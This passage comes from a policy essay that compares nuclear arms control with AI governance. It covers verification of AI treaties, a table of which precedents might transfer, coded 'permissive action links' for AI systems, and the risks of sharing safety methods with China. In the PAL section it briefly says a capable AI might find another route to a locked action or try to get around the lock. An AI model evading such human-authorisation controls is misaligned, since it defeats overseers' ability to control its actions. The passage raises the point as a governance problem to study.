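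The political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control often fails because an inspection thorough enough to catch cheating also reveals too much. *The Manhattan Trap* (2025) applies their argument to AI. Agreements are most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a weapon from civilian technology and when the weapon is not integrated into everything else a country does, but AI in general meets neither condition.

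Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, is more hopeful, because inspectors could track advanced chips much as they track uranium. It is unclear how many sites they would have to visit, or how many secrets they would see. Even good inspection methods would not guarantee access. In August 2022, Russia halted inspections under New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

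The last difference is in strategic value. A country with enough warheads to retaliate after any attack gains little from a few hundred more, which made it easier for the superpowers to accept limits in 1972. Horowitz and Kahn (2025), in *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*, argue that having even one crude bomb changes a country's position, while the value of AI rises gradually with its performance. There is no obvious level of AI performance that would be enough for a government. *The Tragedy of Productivity* points out that better AI also makes money, so companies would keep improving it even if the military rivalry ended.

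One model of technology races in Hatz's review weakens the idea that rivals bargain more easily once they are equal. In that model, closely matched competitors are especially dangerous. If a small improvement could put either side ahead, equality might make both hurry.

The older agreements depended on different conditions, and some of those still hold for AI:

| Precedent | What it depended on | Would it work for AI? |
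|---|---|---|
| Hotline, and the Incidents at Sea Agreement | A shared wish to avoid accidents | Yes, if companies report accidents quickly |
| Joint measurement of nuclear tests, 1988 | One quantity that both sides could measure | Yes, for narrow claims such as the size of a training run |
| Antarctic and Outer Space treaties | Banning things neither side had built or much wanted | Only for uses that both still reject, such as letting AI decide to launch nuclear weapons |
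| ABM Treaty | Large sites visible to satellites, and rough parity | In part: satellites can find data centres but not see what runs in them |
| International Atomic Energy Agency | Scarce material that inspectors can measure | In part, for advanced chips; not for models that anyone can copy |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty | Detecting violations from abroad | No, because software tests leave no comparable signal |
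| Baruch Plan | International ownership of every dangerous plant | No; it failed even when governments controlled the technology |

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, makes a similar distinction. Nuclear-style institutions might suit AI that is very dangerous, expensive to acquire and dependent on equipment that inspectors can monitor. For dangerous AI that is easy to obtain, Vermeer suggests the rules for genetic engineering, a model closer to Asilomar than to arms control. Horowitz and Kahn prefer bodies like those that set standards for aviation and telecommunications.

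### A permissive action link for AI

According to Hatz, Ding applies his theory about sharing nuclear safety methods to proposals for "Permissive Action Links for AI". Permissive Action Links (PALs) are coded locks, and an AI version could go in at least three places.

The simplest safeguard would be outside the model. For example, an AI system that controls part of a power grid might be unable to shut down a substation until two officials enter codes. A rival's engineers could build their own version from a description, as with the first nuclear locks. The safeguard would not stop a model that found another way to the same result, or prevent officials from approving whatever the model suggested.

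Developers could instead encrypt the model itself so that it runs only on approved machines. Singer and his co-authors list shared standards for protecting models as a possible subject for cooperation, as long as each side keeps its own security arrangements secret. But a thief who obtained an unencrypted copy could copy it freely, which nobody can do with a warhead. Encryption would also be useless for open models, which include most Chinese ones.

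A lock inside the chip would be harder to remove, but a rival would find it much harder to accept. Pakistani officers distrusted American nuclear locks, and Chinese regulators have similar doubts about Nvidia's chips. American and Chinese engineers would probably have to design such a lock together, and their governments are far from allowing that.

The nuclear precedent therefore supports sharing simple ideas about human authorisation, but gives much less support to one country building a lock for another. A PAL was also designed to stop people from misusing a weapon, whereas a capable AI system might itself try to get around the lock.

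### Leaks, delay and trade

Critics of technical talks worry most about giving away useful knowledge. RAND gives several examples of safety methods that have other uses. Developers train models on people's ratings of their answers to make the models behave well, but the same method can teach a model Communist Party ideology. A test of whether a model can carry out cyber attacks could also help train it to do so. Research into how models work internally has occasionally led to more efficient designs.

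Sheehan replies that a technique's safety benefits should be weighed against the capabilities it adds. If a technique would make a model 25 per cent safer and only 2 per cent more capable, Americans should probably want their adversaries to use it. Chinese researchers may also discover most of these methods themselves. RAND accepts this last point, but thinks that even a few months' lead could matter if progress speeds up.

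Sheehan's figures leave out the possibility that a government may use a safer system more often. If the risk from each use falls by 25 per cent but the rival uses AI a third more often, the total risk stays the same. According to RAND, the same worry about nuclear locks was one reason American officials did not share them with Pakistan.

Both sides have some historical evidence. Atoms for Peace spread knowledge and material that helped India build its first bomb, but the American and Russian weapons laboratories worked together for years while exchanging only unclassified information. These cases favour narrow exchanges with clear limits. RAND likewise considers non-technical subjects such as risk management safer than joint research.

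Another objection is that China could use talks to gain time. Kimmel reports the view that long negotiations delay changes to the status quo, which China wants in some areas. He accepts that both governments may have reasons to "talk but do nothing", such as wanting to look responsible. In response, he proposes choosing subjects where both face the same danger and preparing American countermeasures on everything else.

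This objection is stronger the more the United States gives up while it talks. So far it has given up little, since it has kept tightening its chip controls. Pausing AI development without inspections would risk far more, so the objection is a good reason to reject an unverified slowdown but a poor reason to reject exchanging information.

Trade is harder to keep out of the talks. Sheehan says American officials should walk away if China offers more work on safety only in return for chips, because a government that acts on safety as a favour will do it half-heartedly. Thorbecke also wants the talks kept apart from economic competition, and Kimmel would leave export controls to the economic channels that already cover them. But leaving the controls out gives Chinese officials less reason to attend, since the controls are their main complaint. It also asks them to separate two policies that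 the United States justifies on the same national security grounds.

Earlier talks offer evidence both for and against linking issues. The superpowers agreed to keep nuclear weapons out of space soon after Soviet diplomats stopped linking the subject to American bases abroad. But the threat of sanctions helped secure Xi's 2015 promise on trade secrets, though that promise broke down during the trade war.
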